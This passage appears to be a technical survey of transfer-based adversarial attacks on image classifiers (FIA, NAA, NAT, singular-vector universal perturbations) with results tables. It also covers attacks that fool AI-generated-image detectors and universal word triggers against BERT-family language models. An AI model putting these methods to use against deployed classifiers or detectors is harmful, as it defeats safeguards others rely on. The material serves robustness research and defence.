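3. Add up the $N$ gradients and divide by the Euclidean length of the sum:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h}\right|_{x \odot M_n}, \qquad C = \left\|\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h}\right|_{x \odot M_n}\right\|_2 .$$

4. Run MI-FGSM on the unmasked image, stepping against the gradient so as to lower the weighted sum of activations:

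$$\mathcal{L}(x^{*}) = \sum_{k} \bar\Delta_k\, h_k(x^{*}).$$

A positive weight means that the true class's score rises with the activation, so the attack lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Once the attacker has the weights, the attack no longer uses the layers after $h$, because $\mathcal{L}$ is computed at the hidden layer. The weights stay fixed for all ten steps.

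Dividing by $C$ does not change the finished image. MI-FGSM normalizes each gradient, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every step unchanged.

The main experiments used 30 masked copies, the usual limit of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The attacked layer was Mixed_5b in Inception-v3, Conv3_3 in VGG-16, Conv_4a in Inception-ResNet-v2 and the last layer of the second block in ResNet-152. Mixed_5b comes earlier in Inception-v3 than Mixed_6e, the layer that the SVD feature attack uses.

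Wang, Guo and colleagues dropped 30% of the pixels for normally trained targets and 10% for adversarially trained ones, because these values worked best. A real attacker may not know how the target was trained. The researchers also tried a few middle layers and kept the one that performed best.

With these settings FIA fooled Inception-v4 83.5% of the time from Inception-v3, roughly twice the rate of FDA or MI-FGSM.

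The weights measure only the effect on the true class's logit, but the predicted class depends on differences between logits. An activation that raises every class's logit equally gets a large weight, even though lowering it cannot change the prediction.

### What the averaging removes

An attacker could skip the masks and use the gradient from the clean image. Wang, Guo and colleagues found these raw gradients noisy, with large values in parts of the image away from the object. They attribute the noise to the surrogate, because a classifier learns any pattern that improves its accuracy, including some too faint for people to see. They expect different models to learn different faint patterns, so an attack guided by the raw gradient would target some patterns that other models don't use.

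Random masking destroys fine detail but keeps the object's overall shape and texture. Gradients related to the object should therefore look similar from one masked copy to the next, while gradients related to fine detail should change. Write the gradient from copy $n$ as

$$\Delta_n = S + R_n,$$

where $S$ is the average over all possible masks and $R_n$ is the deviation for this particular mask. The masks are independent, so averaging 30 gradients shrinks the typical deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. The average approaches $S$ as the number of copies grows.

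This part of the argument is plain statistics, but it is uncertain whether $S$ contains only features that other models share. If the surrogate has an unusual response to an object's outline, that response will appear in nearly every masked copy and remain after averaging.

The experiments are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three objectives: the plain size of the feature change, the change weighted by the raw gradient, and the change weighted by the averaged gradient. Weighting by the averaged gradient did much better in every case. Success also rose with the number of copies and gradually levelled off, as it would if averaging were removing noise. Dropping half the pixels greatly reduced success, presumably because too little of the object remained.

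Input-transformation attacks such as DI-FGSM also improve transfer by computing gradients on altered copies of the image, but they don't use neuron importance. Some of FIA's gain may therefore come from a smoother gradient, whether or not the weights pick out the object.

### A small example

The two-channel feature map from earlier shows how size and importance can come apart. Suppose the weights are

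$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 7.2 & 0.4 \\ 4.6 & 7.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

leaving out the normalisation. The weighted sum is

$$1 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 4.6 = 0.4 + 0.92 = 1.32.$$

The smallest activation has the largest weight. Lowering it from 0.4 to zero lowers the score by 0.4, while lowering the 4.6 activation by the same amount lowers the score by only 0.08. The two largest activations, both 7.2, have no effect on the score.

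A weight is a rate of change, so it doesn't give an activation's total contribution. The activation of 4.6 contributes 0.92, more than twice as much as the activation of 0.4, despite its smaller weight. If the layer ends in a ReLU, the smaller activation can't fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, any further reduction has to come from the larger one.

FDA would be counterproductive here because it would increase the true class's score. The channel means are 5.9 at position 1 and 3.8 at position 2, so FDA would lower both 7.2s and raise the 4.6 and the 0.4.

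The leading component also misjudges this feature map. It replaces the 0.4 with 3.6 and the 4.6 with 6.4, which turns a score of 1.32 into 4.88. Differentiating through it would change the weights to about

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.31 & 0.42 \\ 0.07 & 0.31 \end{pmatrix},$$

so more than half of the total weight would fall on the two activations that don't matter.

The weights in this example are chosen to disagree with the activations. The two may agree much more often in a real network, but the example doesn't show how often.

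### Attribution along a path

A gradient at a single image can miss an important activation if the output has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, even though removing the activation would reduce the score to 0. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that this saturation problem makes FIA's weights inaccurate. FIA's masked copies of the image may reduce the problem somewhat, but each copy leaves 70% to 90% of the pixels unchanged.

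Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) follows the output along a path from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the real image $x$. The points on the path are $x_\alpha = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Let $F$ be the model's output, taken as a single number. Adding up the gradients along the path gives the total change in the output:

$$A = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

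If the output is close to zero for the black image, $A$ is close to $F(x)$. The chain rule then splits the total among the activations of a hidden layer. The share of activation $h_j$ is

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_\alpha) \left[\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\right] d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to the activation, and the bracket is the rate at which the activation changes along the path. The shares add up to $A$, a property called completeness. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced these shares as conductance, the flow of attribution through a hidden unit.

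Zhang and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over $n$ evenly spaced images. Computing the bracket directly would still take a separate gradient for every activation, or nearly a million gradient operations per image on the path by their estimate. To avoid this, they assumed that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The mean of the product is then the product of the means, and the mean of the bracket is simply the activation's total change:

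$$A_j \approx \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\cdot IA_j, \qquad IA_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_m).$$

They call $IA_j$ the integrated attention. Computing it for all activations at once takes one gradient operation per image on the path. Attack success rose with the number of images, but so did the computation required, and they settled on 30 as a compromise.

They justify the assumption by noting that the sensitivity comes from the layers after $h$ and the rate of change from the layers before it. But both factors change with the same image, so they can easily be correlated. In the levelling-off example, suppose the activation grows steadily from 0 to 4 along the path. The output is sensitive to it for the first quarter of the path, so the integrated attention is 0.25 and the estimated share is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is correct. If the activation instead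 grows slowly at first, as $4\alpha^2$, it reaches 1 halfway along the path. The integrated attention is then 0.5 and the estimate is 2, twice the true share.

The approximation also wasn't needed for speed. The bracket is the derivative of $h_j$ with respect to $\alpha$, so an attacker can multiply each gradient by the change in $h_j$ since the previous image on the path and add up the results, which also takes one gradient operation per image. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) had already shown that conductance is equivalent to path-integrated gradients on the hidden layer, and provided a scalable implementation using standard gradient operations.

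Zhang and colleagues' second defence of the assumption is that it improves transfer. They argue that an attack that treats the early and late layers as related will overfit to the surrogate's particular combination of the two. As partial support, they report that images made on Inception-v3 transfer well to Inception-v4. Their ablations cover the layer, the number of images and the treatment of positive and negative attributions, but do not compare the approximation with the exact attribution.

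### Positive and negative attributions

Some activations support the true class and others count against it. NAA can treat the two groups differently by minimising

$$WA = \sum_{A_j \ge 0} f_p(A_j) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the negative attributions count. The functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ set whether the attack concentrates on large or small attributions. For example, an exponential favours large ones, and a logarithm favours small ones.

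Zhang and colleagues tested logarithmic, square-root, linear, square and exponential functions, and found that two linear functions worked best. The attack succeeded more often as $\gamma$ approached 1 and less often as it rose beyond 1. They concluded that the attack should treat all attributions equally, and used these settings in their main experiments.

With these settings the objective becomes much simpler. The two sums combine into

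$$WA = \sum_j \big(h_j(x^{*}) - h_j(x')\big)\cdot IA_j .$$

The baseline activations and the integrated attention are both fixed before the loop starts, so the gradient depends only on $\sum_j IA_j\, h_j(x^{*})$. Multiplying by the relative activation makes $A_j$ an attribution but doesn't change the direction of the attack. The sum is FIA's objective with different weights. FIA averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the image, while NAA averages them over 30 copies that range from nearly black to full brightness. NAA's implementation also adds noise to the copies, following SmoothGrad.

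Changing the copies still affected the results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA and NAA were close on Inception-v4, at 83.2% and 85.0%. On an Inception-v3 trained against adversarial images from an ensemble of three models, FIA reached 36.1% and NAA 50.5%. Tuning may explain part of this larger gap, because Wang, Guo and colleagues had reported 43.9% for FIA on that target with their lower drop rate.

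### Other ways to choose the weights

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues call FIA's weight matrix crucial to the attack's transferability and describe several attempts to improve the matrix. The Random Patch Attack masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. The Double Adversarial Neuron Attribution Attack replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one. The Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack recalculates the weights during the attack and combines them using momentum, whereas FIA fixes them at the start.

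The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) takes its weights from the intermediate images that an ordinary iterative attack produces. It also treats positive and negative factors differently, although Zhang and colleagues had found that treating them equally worked best for NAA.

These choices make a large difference. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang, Ge and colleagues measured attack success rates of 71.2% for FIA and 94.1% for BFA against VGG-16. Against the vision transformer ViT, the rates fell to 12.6% and 52.7%. FIA's result on ViT is slightly below plain MI-FGSM's 14.5%, so weighting by importance doesn't guarantee better transfer to a very different architecture.

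### One generator per channel

Generator attacks avoid the step-by-step loop by training a network that takes any image and outputs a perturbed version in one pass. Several earlier methods trained this generator to move the surrogate's middle-layer features as far as possible from their clean values, without weighting the features by importance.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, looked at which features one of these generators, LTP, changes. They use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, while FIA and NAA give each position in a channel its own weight. In a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, LTP changed one channel strongly and a handful moderately, and left 424 (83%) largely unaffected. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular textures, and the same circular pattern appeared in the adversarial images.

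An attack can apparently maximize total distance by pushing a few easily moved channels very far. The success of the resulting images then depends on whether the target model responds to the same texture.

Their method, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), trains a separate generator for each channel $j$ to increase the distance in that channel alone:

$$\big\| f^{\,j}(x) - f^{\,j}(x_a) \big\|_2^2,$$

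where $x_a$ is the generator's output. Training 512 generators in full would cost too much, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for about 15 minutes on 3.12% of the ImageNet training set. They ranked the generators by how well their images fooled a separate model, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40.

The tests used 5,000 images, a limit of 10 and 41 target models. The table gives average fooling rates in percent. A query means trying one adversarial image on the target, and the attack counts as successful if any of these images fools the target.

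| Targets | Best earlier generator | NAT, 1 query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional models | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient models | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

Only the one-query column compares the methods on equal terms, because each earlier method had one generator and one try. There, NAT beat all four earlier generators on 38 of the 41 models and lost narrowly on AlexNet and two versions of ViT. The results in the later columns depend on feedback from the target, which a pure transfer attack doesn't have.

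Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on DenseNet-121, which was also one of the targets, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the results. When they ranked the generators on the surrogate instead, the 40-query averages fell by at most about two points.

NAT supports one premise of weighting neurons by importance, that an attack that simply maximises the change in a layer can neglect most of that layer. It offers less support for the premise that gradients can identify the channels that matter, because Nakka and Alahi found their channels by trying all 512 and keeping the ones that worked. They also tested only one layer of one surrogate, and some of the 40 generators may target overlapping concepts.

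### Attacking detectors of AI-generated images

*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies importance weights outside object recognition, to fool models that judge whether a picture is real or synthetic. These detectors often rely on faint statistical traces, including unusual patterns in an image's frequencies, so weights based on recognisable objects may miss the features the detectors use.

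Their method, DuFIA, averages two sets of weights. The first is the average gradient over progressively brighter copies of the image, much like NAA's integrated attention but computed from the classification loss $J$:

$$\lambda^{(s)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial J(\tfrac{i}{N}x,\, y)}{\partial h}.$$

For the second, the attacker adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to the image, converts it to frequencies with a discrete cosine transform (DCT), multiplies each frequency by a random number close to 1, and converts it back:

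$$x^{(f)} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x + \xi)\big), \qquad \lambda^{(f)} = \frac{\partial J(x^{(f)}, y)}{\partial h}.$$

The final weights are $\lambda = (\lambda^{(s)} + \lambda^{(f)})/2$. The attack raises the weighted sum $\sum \lambda \odot h(x^{*})$ because its weights come from the loss, whereas FIA takes its weights from the true class's score and lowers the weighted sum.

Zhu and colleagues made adversarial images against a detector called UnivFD, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8, and tested them on five other detectors. The table gives each detector's accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

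| Detector | No attack | MI-FGSM | FIA | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 59.2 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| Cozz | 67.7 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| DRCT | 76.7 | 51.7 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Rajan | 59.9 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| RINE | 86.1 | 38.6 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

Detector accuracy is lowest under DuFIA in every row, but only 0.2 to 2.8 points lower than under FIA. Two of the detectors were right only about 60% of the time before any attack, which left little room for a difference.

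Zhu and colleagues also seem to have tested FIA without the averaging over masked copies that Wang, Guo and colleagues considered essential, which would weaken the comparison. They describe FIA's weights as the gradient at the original image and leave out the masked copies. When they removed both of DuFIA's perturbations in a separate test on images from CycleGAN, an image generator, the accuracies matched those listed for FIA on all six detectors.

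The same test measures the effects of DuFIA's two sources of weights separately. Average accuracy over the six detectors, including the surrogate, was 38.8% with neither perturbation, 36.1% with the brightness copies, 34.9% with the frequency changes and 34.4% with both. Changing the frequencies once lowered accuracy more than averaging over brightness did, and using both lowered it by only another half point.

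## Using the singular vectors of a layer's Jacobian

Khrulkov and Oseledets compute one singular vector of a layer's Jacobian and add it to every image, without a base attack. The SVD feature attack and the neuron-importance attacks FIA and NAA instead compute a new perturbation for each image.

### From a layer to a perturbation

The attacker looks for the perturbation $\eta$ that changes the output of layer $i$ the most, using the linear approximation $J_i(x)\,\eta$ for the change:

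$$\max_{\eta}\ \|J_i(x)\,\eta\|_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_p = L.$$

Doubling $\eta$ doubles $J_i(x)\,\eta$, so the attacker can solve the problem for $L=1$ and scale the solution afterwards. The solution for $L=1$ is the $(p,q)$-singular vector, and the size of the change it causes is the $(p,q)$-singular value. The negative of this vector is an equally good solution, because reversing the sign of $\eta$ only reverses the sign of the change.

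The true class doesn't appear in this problem, so the attacker needs no labels. The layers after $i$ don't appear either. Khrulkov and Oseledets assume that a large enough disturbance at layer $i$ will pass through them and change the prediction.

Setting $p=\infty$ limits the change to each pixel, while $q$ determines how the change in the layer is measured. With $q=1$, the measure is the total change over all activations, and with $q=\infty$, it is the change in the most affected activation. Between these values, a larger $q$ gives more weight to the most affected activations.

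Take a layer with two activations and two input pixels, and reuse the matrix from the earlier example as its Jacobian:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 7.2 & 0.4 \\ 4.6 & 7.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = \infty, \quad q = 2.$$

Each pixel can move by at most 1, so the allowed perturbations fill a square. The length of $J\eta$ is a convex function of $\eta$, which means that its maximum lies at a corner. Opposite corners give the same length, and that leaves two to check:

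$$J\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7.6\\11.8\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(length 14.04)}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6.8\\-2.6\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(length 7.28)}.$$

The perturbation $(1,1)$ produces the largest change when each pixel can change by at most 1. The ordinary singular vector, which assumes a Euclidean limit, is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Scaled until its larger entry reaches 1, it becomes $(1, 0.75)$ and produces a change of length 12.5. This is smaller than the change from $(1,1)$ because a quarter of the second pixel's allowance is unused.

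An image with 150,528 pixel values has $2^{150528}$ corners, too many to check. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, list the problem as NP-hard for $p=\infty$ with $q=1$ or $q=2$, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. The case $q=\infty$ is much easier because the attacker only has to find the row of $J$ whose absolute values have the largest sum and copy the signs of its entries. In the example, the sums are 7.6 and 11.8, so the attacker uses the second row, which again gives $(1,1)$.

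FGSM is the special case where the loss replaces the hidden layer. The Jacobian then has a single row, which is the gradient, and the solution is the gradient's sign.

### One vector for many images

To get a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets add up the disturbance over a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_b$:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_p = L}\ \sum_{j=1}^{b} \|J_i(x_j)\,\eta\|_q^q .$$

Stacking the $b$ Jacobians vertically gives a matrix $J$ with one column per pixel value. The sum equals $\|J\eta\|_q^q$, so this is the original problem with a taller matrix.

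The stacked matrix is far too large to store. The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs for each image, so a batch of 64 images gives about 7.7 trillion entries, or roughly 30 TB. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid building it by using a generalised power method, which Boyd developed in 1974 and which only needs products of the matrix with vectors. For $p=\infty$ it runs as follows:

1. Start from some $\eta$ and compute the change in the layer, $b = J\eta$.
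2. Replace each entry $b_k$ with $\mathrm{sign}(b_k)\,|b_k|^{q-1}$, and call the result $\psi_q(b)$.
3. Carry this back to the pixels: $d = J^{\top}\psi_q(b)$.
4. Set $\eta = \mathrm{sign}(d)$ and repeat until the singular value settles.

If $p=q=2$ and we divide $d$ by its length instead of taking its sign, this becomes the standard power method for the leading singular vector. In step 2, $q$ determines how strongly an activation's weight depends on how much it changes. At $q=10$, an activation that changes twice as much as another gets $2^9 = 512$ times the weight, while at $q=1$ both get the same weight.

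Automatic differentiation computes $J_i^{\top}v$ and $J_i\eta$ in a fraction of a second each. The first is the gradient of $v^{\top} f_i(x)$ with respect to the pixels, which takes one backward pass. The second is the gradient of $\eta^{\top}J_i^{\top}v$ with respect to $v$, since that expression is linear in $v$.

The method can settle on the wrong vector. In the two-pixel example, starting from $(1,1)$ gives $d=(109, 88)$, so $\eta$ stays at $(1,1)$. Starting from $(1,-1)$ gives $d = (37, -16)$, so $\eta$ stays there too, even though the disturbance is only about half the maximum. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that about 60 iterations were enough for the singular value to settle, but this doesn't guarantee that it was the largest one.

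The computation resembles an ordinary iterative attack. Roth and colleagues describe each step of PGD as a forward and backward pass much like one round of the power method. They prove that adversarial training against PGD is equivalent to penalising the $(p,q)$-singular value of the logits' Jacobian, provided that the attack maximises the $q$-norm of the change in the logits, its step size tends to infinity and the network is exactly linear within the allowed perturbations. In their experiments on small CIFAR-10 images, adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian. Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack therefore differs from a gradient attack mainly in using an earlier layer and many images at once.

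An attacker can also use more than the leading vector. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua and colleagues (2025) combine several right singular vectors of what they call the adversarial Jacobian. They report better results than the previous best method in attacks that aim to put a model's top predictions in a chosen order.

### Results on VGG and ResNet

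Khrulkov and Oseledets used $p=\infty$, $q=10$ and the same 64 images throughout. They scaled each vector to a norm of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale and tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives the singular value and the fooling rate, in percent, for four layers of two VGG networks.

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
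|---|---|---|---|---|
| block2_pool | 1,166 | 52 | 785 | 60 |
| block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39 | 1,275 | 33 |
| block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50 | 1,601 | 50 |
| block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50 | 3,064 | 52 |

On ResNet50, the best of four layers was the first convolution, with 44%, and the other three reached 34% or 35%.

A larger singular value did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate. In both VGG networks, the layer with the smallest singular value in the table produced the best perturbation. On ResNet50, the largest of the four values, 139, corresponded to a fooling rate of 34%, while a value of 60 corresponded to 44%.

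Singular values from different layers are hard to compare because the scale of a hidden layer is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's output by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the earlier layer's singular values 10 times larger.

Khrulkov and Oseledets still see a rough correspondence between networks, writing that the singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet50, which is also the order of the best fooling rates. The table does show low values for ResNet50, but VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 at all four layers, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

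The attack needs few images. On VGG-19, a vector computed from 16 images had a fooling rate of 56%, and with $q=5$ the rate levelled off at about 63% as the batch grew. The first algorithm for universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, repeatedly looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary for each image in turn. It reached roughly 20% from 128 images and needed about 3,000 to reach 60%. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimated that their method reaches 60% in about a minute with 32 images, while the older algorithm takes about 10 minutes to reach 20%.

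Successful perturbations usually left the classifier with low confidence in its new prediction. ResNet50 classified one photograph as mashed potato with 94.2% probability, and after the attack its top prediction was "stole", a kind of shawl, at 21.7%. In some cases where the attack didn't change the prediction, it still greatly reduced the prediction's probability.

Khrulkov and Oseledets measured transfer by trying each network's best vector on the other two networks. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

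| Vector computed on | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| VGG-19 | 60 | 60 | 47 |
| ResNet50 | 39 | 38 | 44 |

The VGG-19 vector fooled ResNet50 more often than ResNet50's own vector did, 47% to 44%, and its fooling rate on VGG-16 was 8 points higher than that of VGG-16's own vector. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so the choice of test images can't explain these gaps. But each network had only one vector, computed from one batch, and a different batch or starting point might have changed the ranking.

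ResNet50's own vector may have been a poor one. The power method maximises the disturbance at one layer of the surrogate rather than the fooling rate, so a vector from another network can have a higher fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the VGG-19 vector transfers well because it resembles a pattern of edges.

### A sparse version

The perturbations so far are dense, meaning they change nearly every pixel by the full allowance. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) instead changes a few pixels by a lot. It keeps the same objective and adds the constraint $\|\eta\|_0 \le k$, where $\|\eta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $\eta$.

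The change to the power method is small. With the weights on the activations fixed, the best perturbation maximises $d^{\top}\eta$, where $d$ is the vector from step 3. Every entry of $\eta$ lies between −1 and 1, so entry $j$ contributes at most $|d_j|$. The attacker therefore sets the $k$ entries with the largest $|d_j|$ to $\operatorname{sign}(d_j)$ and the rest to zero.

In the two-pixel example, $d = (109, 88)$, so with $k=1$ the method keeps only the first pixel. This produces a disturbance of 8.54, compared with 7.21 for the second pixel alone. On real networks, the method converges only from a narrow range of starting points. To reduce this problem, Kuvshinova and colleagues start with a larger $k$ and lower it gradually.

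They computed each perturbation from 256 images, used 5,000 others to choose the settings, and tested on the rest of the 50,000 validation images. The settings included the layer, the value of $q$ and whether to alter single pixels or small square patches. The perturbation could alter 5% of the pixels by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a black pixel white. For comparison, they ran the dense attack at 10/255, searching separately over layers and $q$.

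The table gives fooling rates in percent. The last two columns are averages over the vectors computed on the other eight models. DeiT is a vision transformer similar to ViT, and EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks designed partly by an automated search.

| Target | Own vector, dense | Own vector, sparse | Others' vectors, dense | Others' vectors, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 35.9 | 94.8 | 23.8 | 80.5 |
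| ResNet101 | 50.1 | 94.6 | 24.7 | 88.6 |
| Wide ResNet101 | 36.4 | 94.4 | 23.2 | 88.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 34.3 | 89.1 | 23.2 | 82.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 27.9 | 85.0 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| ViT | 26.0 | 52.5 | 15.2 | 29.8 |
| DeiT | 31.1 | 43.4 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 34.4 | 37.1 | 23.1 | 24.9 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 13.5 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

The sparse vector has a higher fooling rate than the dense one on its own network in all nine cases, although by less than 3 points on the two EfficientNets. Over all 72 pairs of different models, the average fooling rate is 21.6% for the dense attack and 53.6% for the sparse one.

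The dense average is well below the 38% to 60% that Khrulkov and Oseledets measured between their three networks. Dense vectors transferred weakly here even between closely related networks, with 26.5% from ResNet101 to ResNet152. The VGG networks, which gave the best results in the earlier paper, aren't among these nine.

The dense attack fools the target more often than the sparse attack in 11 of the 72 pairs. Most of these margins are small and occur on targets that resist both attacks, such as EfficientNetB0. Two are large, both on InceptionV3. The dense vector from DenseNet161 fooled it 90.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the sparse vector. For the vectors from ResNet152, the rates were 88.1% and 60.4%.

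These two results are strange because the other six dense vectors fooled InceptionV3 only 14% of the time on average, and its own dense vector fooled it 27.9% of the time. InceptionV3 takes larger images than most of the other models, so Kuvshinova and colleagues had to pad the perturbations with zeros to fit. Padding can't be the whole explanation, since they would have padded the vectors from ViT and Wide ResNet101 in the same way, and those fooled InceptionV3 only 14% and 16% of the time.

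### Unequal budgets

The comparison favours the sparse attack because its perturbation can be much larger. The dense attack moves each pixel value by 10 on the 0–255 scale. If the sparse attack moves 5% of the values by 255, the average change is similar, at about 13. But the root-mean-square change, which is proportional to Euclidean length, is 57 compared with 10, so the sparse perturbation can be more than five times as long. The real figures for the sparse attack may be lower, since a white pixel can't get any brighter.

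Kuvshinova and colleagues also measured how many pixels the sparse attack must alter to match the dense attack's fooling rate on the same network. It needed 0.27% of pixels for ResNet152, 0.37% for ResNet101, 0.5% for DenseNet161 and 0.56% for InceptionV3. Under the same assumption, the root-mean-square change at those settings is 13 to 19, still above the dense attack's 10, but the average change is at most 1.4, far below the dense attack's.

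That comparison tests each vector only on its own network. The transfer results use the 5% setting, so they don't separate the effect of sparsity from that of greater strength. The abstract of the 2025 journal version of *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* nevertheless states that the sparsity constraint plays an important role in transfer.

The theory also fits the sparse attack less well. The Jacobian approximates a layer's response to small changes, but a sparse attack can turn a black pixel white, which is the largest possible change to a pixel. The singular vector may still be a good way to choose which pixels to alter, but the approximation $J_i(x)\,\eta$ no longer justifies that choice.

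Some of the targets seem to be vulnerable to almost any sparse vector. The vector computed from EfficientNetB3 fooled that network only 15.2% of the time, but it fooled DenseNet161 and the three ResNets between 66% and 77% of the time. Perhaps changing scattered pixels at full strength is enough to confuse these models, wherever the pixels are. Testing the same number of pixels at random positions would settle this, but the paper's main comparison includes only three other computed perturbations and no such control.

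The positions do appear to matter for ViT, because the sparse perturbation formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between the network's image patches. When Kuvshinova and colleagues built the perturbation from 4 by 4 blocks instead of single pixels, its fooling rate on ViT fell from 52.5% to 15.4%.

### Conflicting results on $q$ and the layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets found that larger values of $q$ worked better, up to about 5. Larger values also gave clearer edge-like patterns. They had expected $q=\infty$ to be best and suggested that 5 works as a smoother substitute. By contrast, Kuvshinova and colleagues found that the best sparse attack used $q=1$ on all nine models, and that the dense attack also became weaker on most models as $q$ rose.

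The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. The earlier one comes from a single layer of VGG-19. For their own curves, Kuvshinova and colleagues ran the dense attack at the layers and settings that suited the sparse attack, and these may not suit the dense one. They also observed that $q=1$ spread the altered pixels more evenly over the image, which could help a sparse attack in particular because clustered pixels leave most of the image untouched. The best $q$ probably depends on the network, the layer and the number of pixels the attacker can change.

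The two image studies had more consistent results on layer depth. In both, layers near the input tended to give better perturbations than layers near the output. For ViT and DeiT, the first transformer block worked best.

In *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023) adapted the attack to text. They attacked the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with triggers, short strings of words placed in front of every input, such as "WHY voted beyond". Because words can't change by small amounts, the method uses the Jacobian of a hidden layer to rank candidate words, then keeps the ones that change the most predictions. Larger values of $q$ worked better, and so did higher layers, in contrast to the earlier result on depth. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest that the triggers exploit biases the models picked up in fine-tuning, which mainly alters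 the higher layers.

When triggers were tested on the model they were made for, the method did about as well as an earlier one that attacks the output, with average fooling rates of 43.2% and 43.1% for triggers of up to six tokens. When triggers were transferred to another model, the method did better in 14 of 18 cases, by 9.3 points on average. But Tsymboi and colleagues tried triggers from every layer on the target model and kept the best, while they tried only one trigger from the earlier method. They acknowledge that this extra tuning plays a crucial role, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden-layer triggers transfer better without it.

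### Median filtering and a penalty on the Jacobian

A median filter should easily remove isolated extreme pixels, because it replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and a single altered pixel is almost never the median of a 3 by 3 window. Kuvshinova and colleagues applied median filters to images with the sparse perturbation. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

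| Target | No filter | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 11×11 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1 | 17.3 | 29.3 | 41.0 | 67.0 | 82.3 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 24.1 | 41.7 | 59.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1 | 95.3 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 79.7 | 88.3 |

The smallest filter roughly halved the fooling rate on EfficientNetB0 and cut it by about 40% on EfficientNetB3. Larger filters did worse because they blur the image so much that the prediction changes anyway. On DenseNet161 the 3 by 3 filter raised the fooling rate, which is hard to explain if it removed most of the altered pixels. The comparison doesn't include fooling rates for clean images after filtering, which would show how much of the fooling rate comes from the blur.

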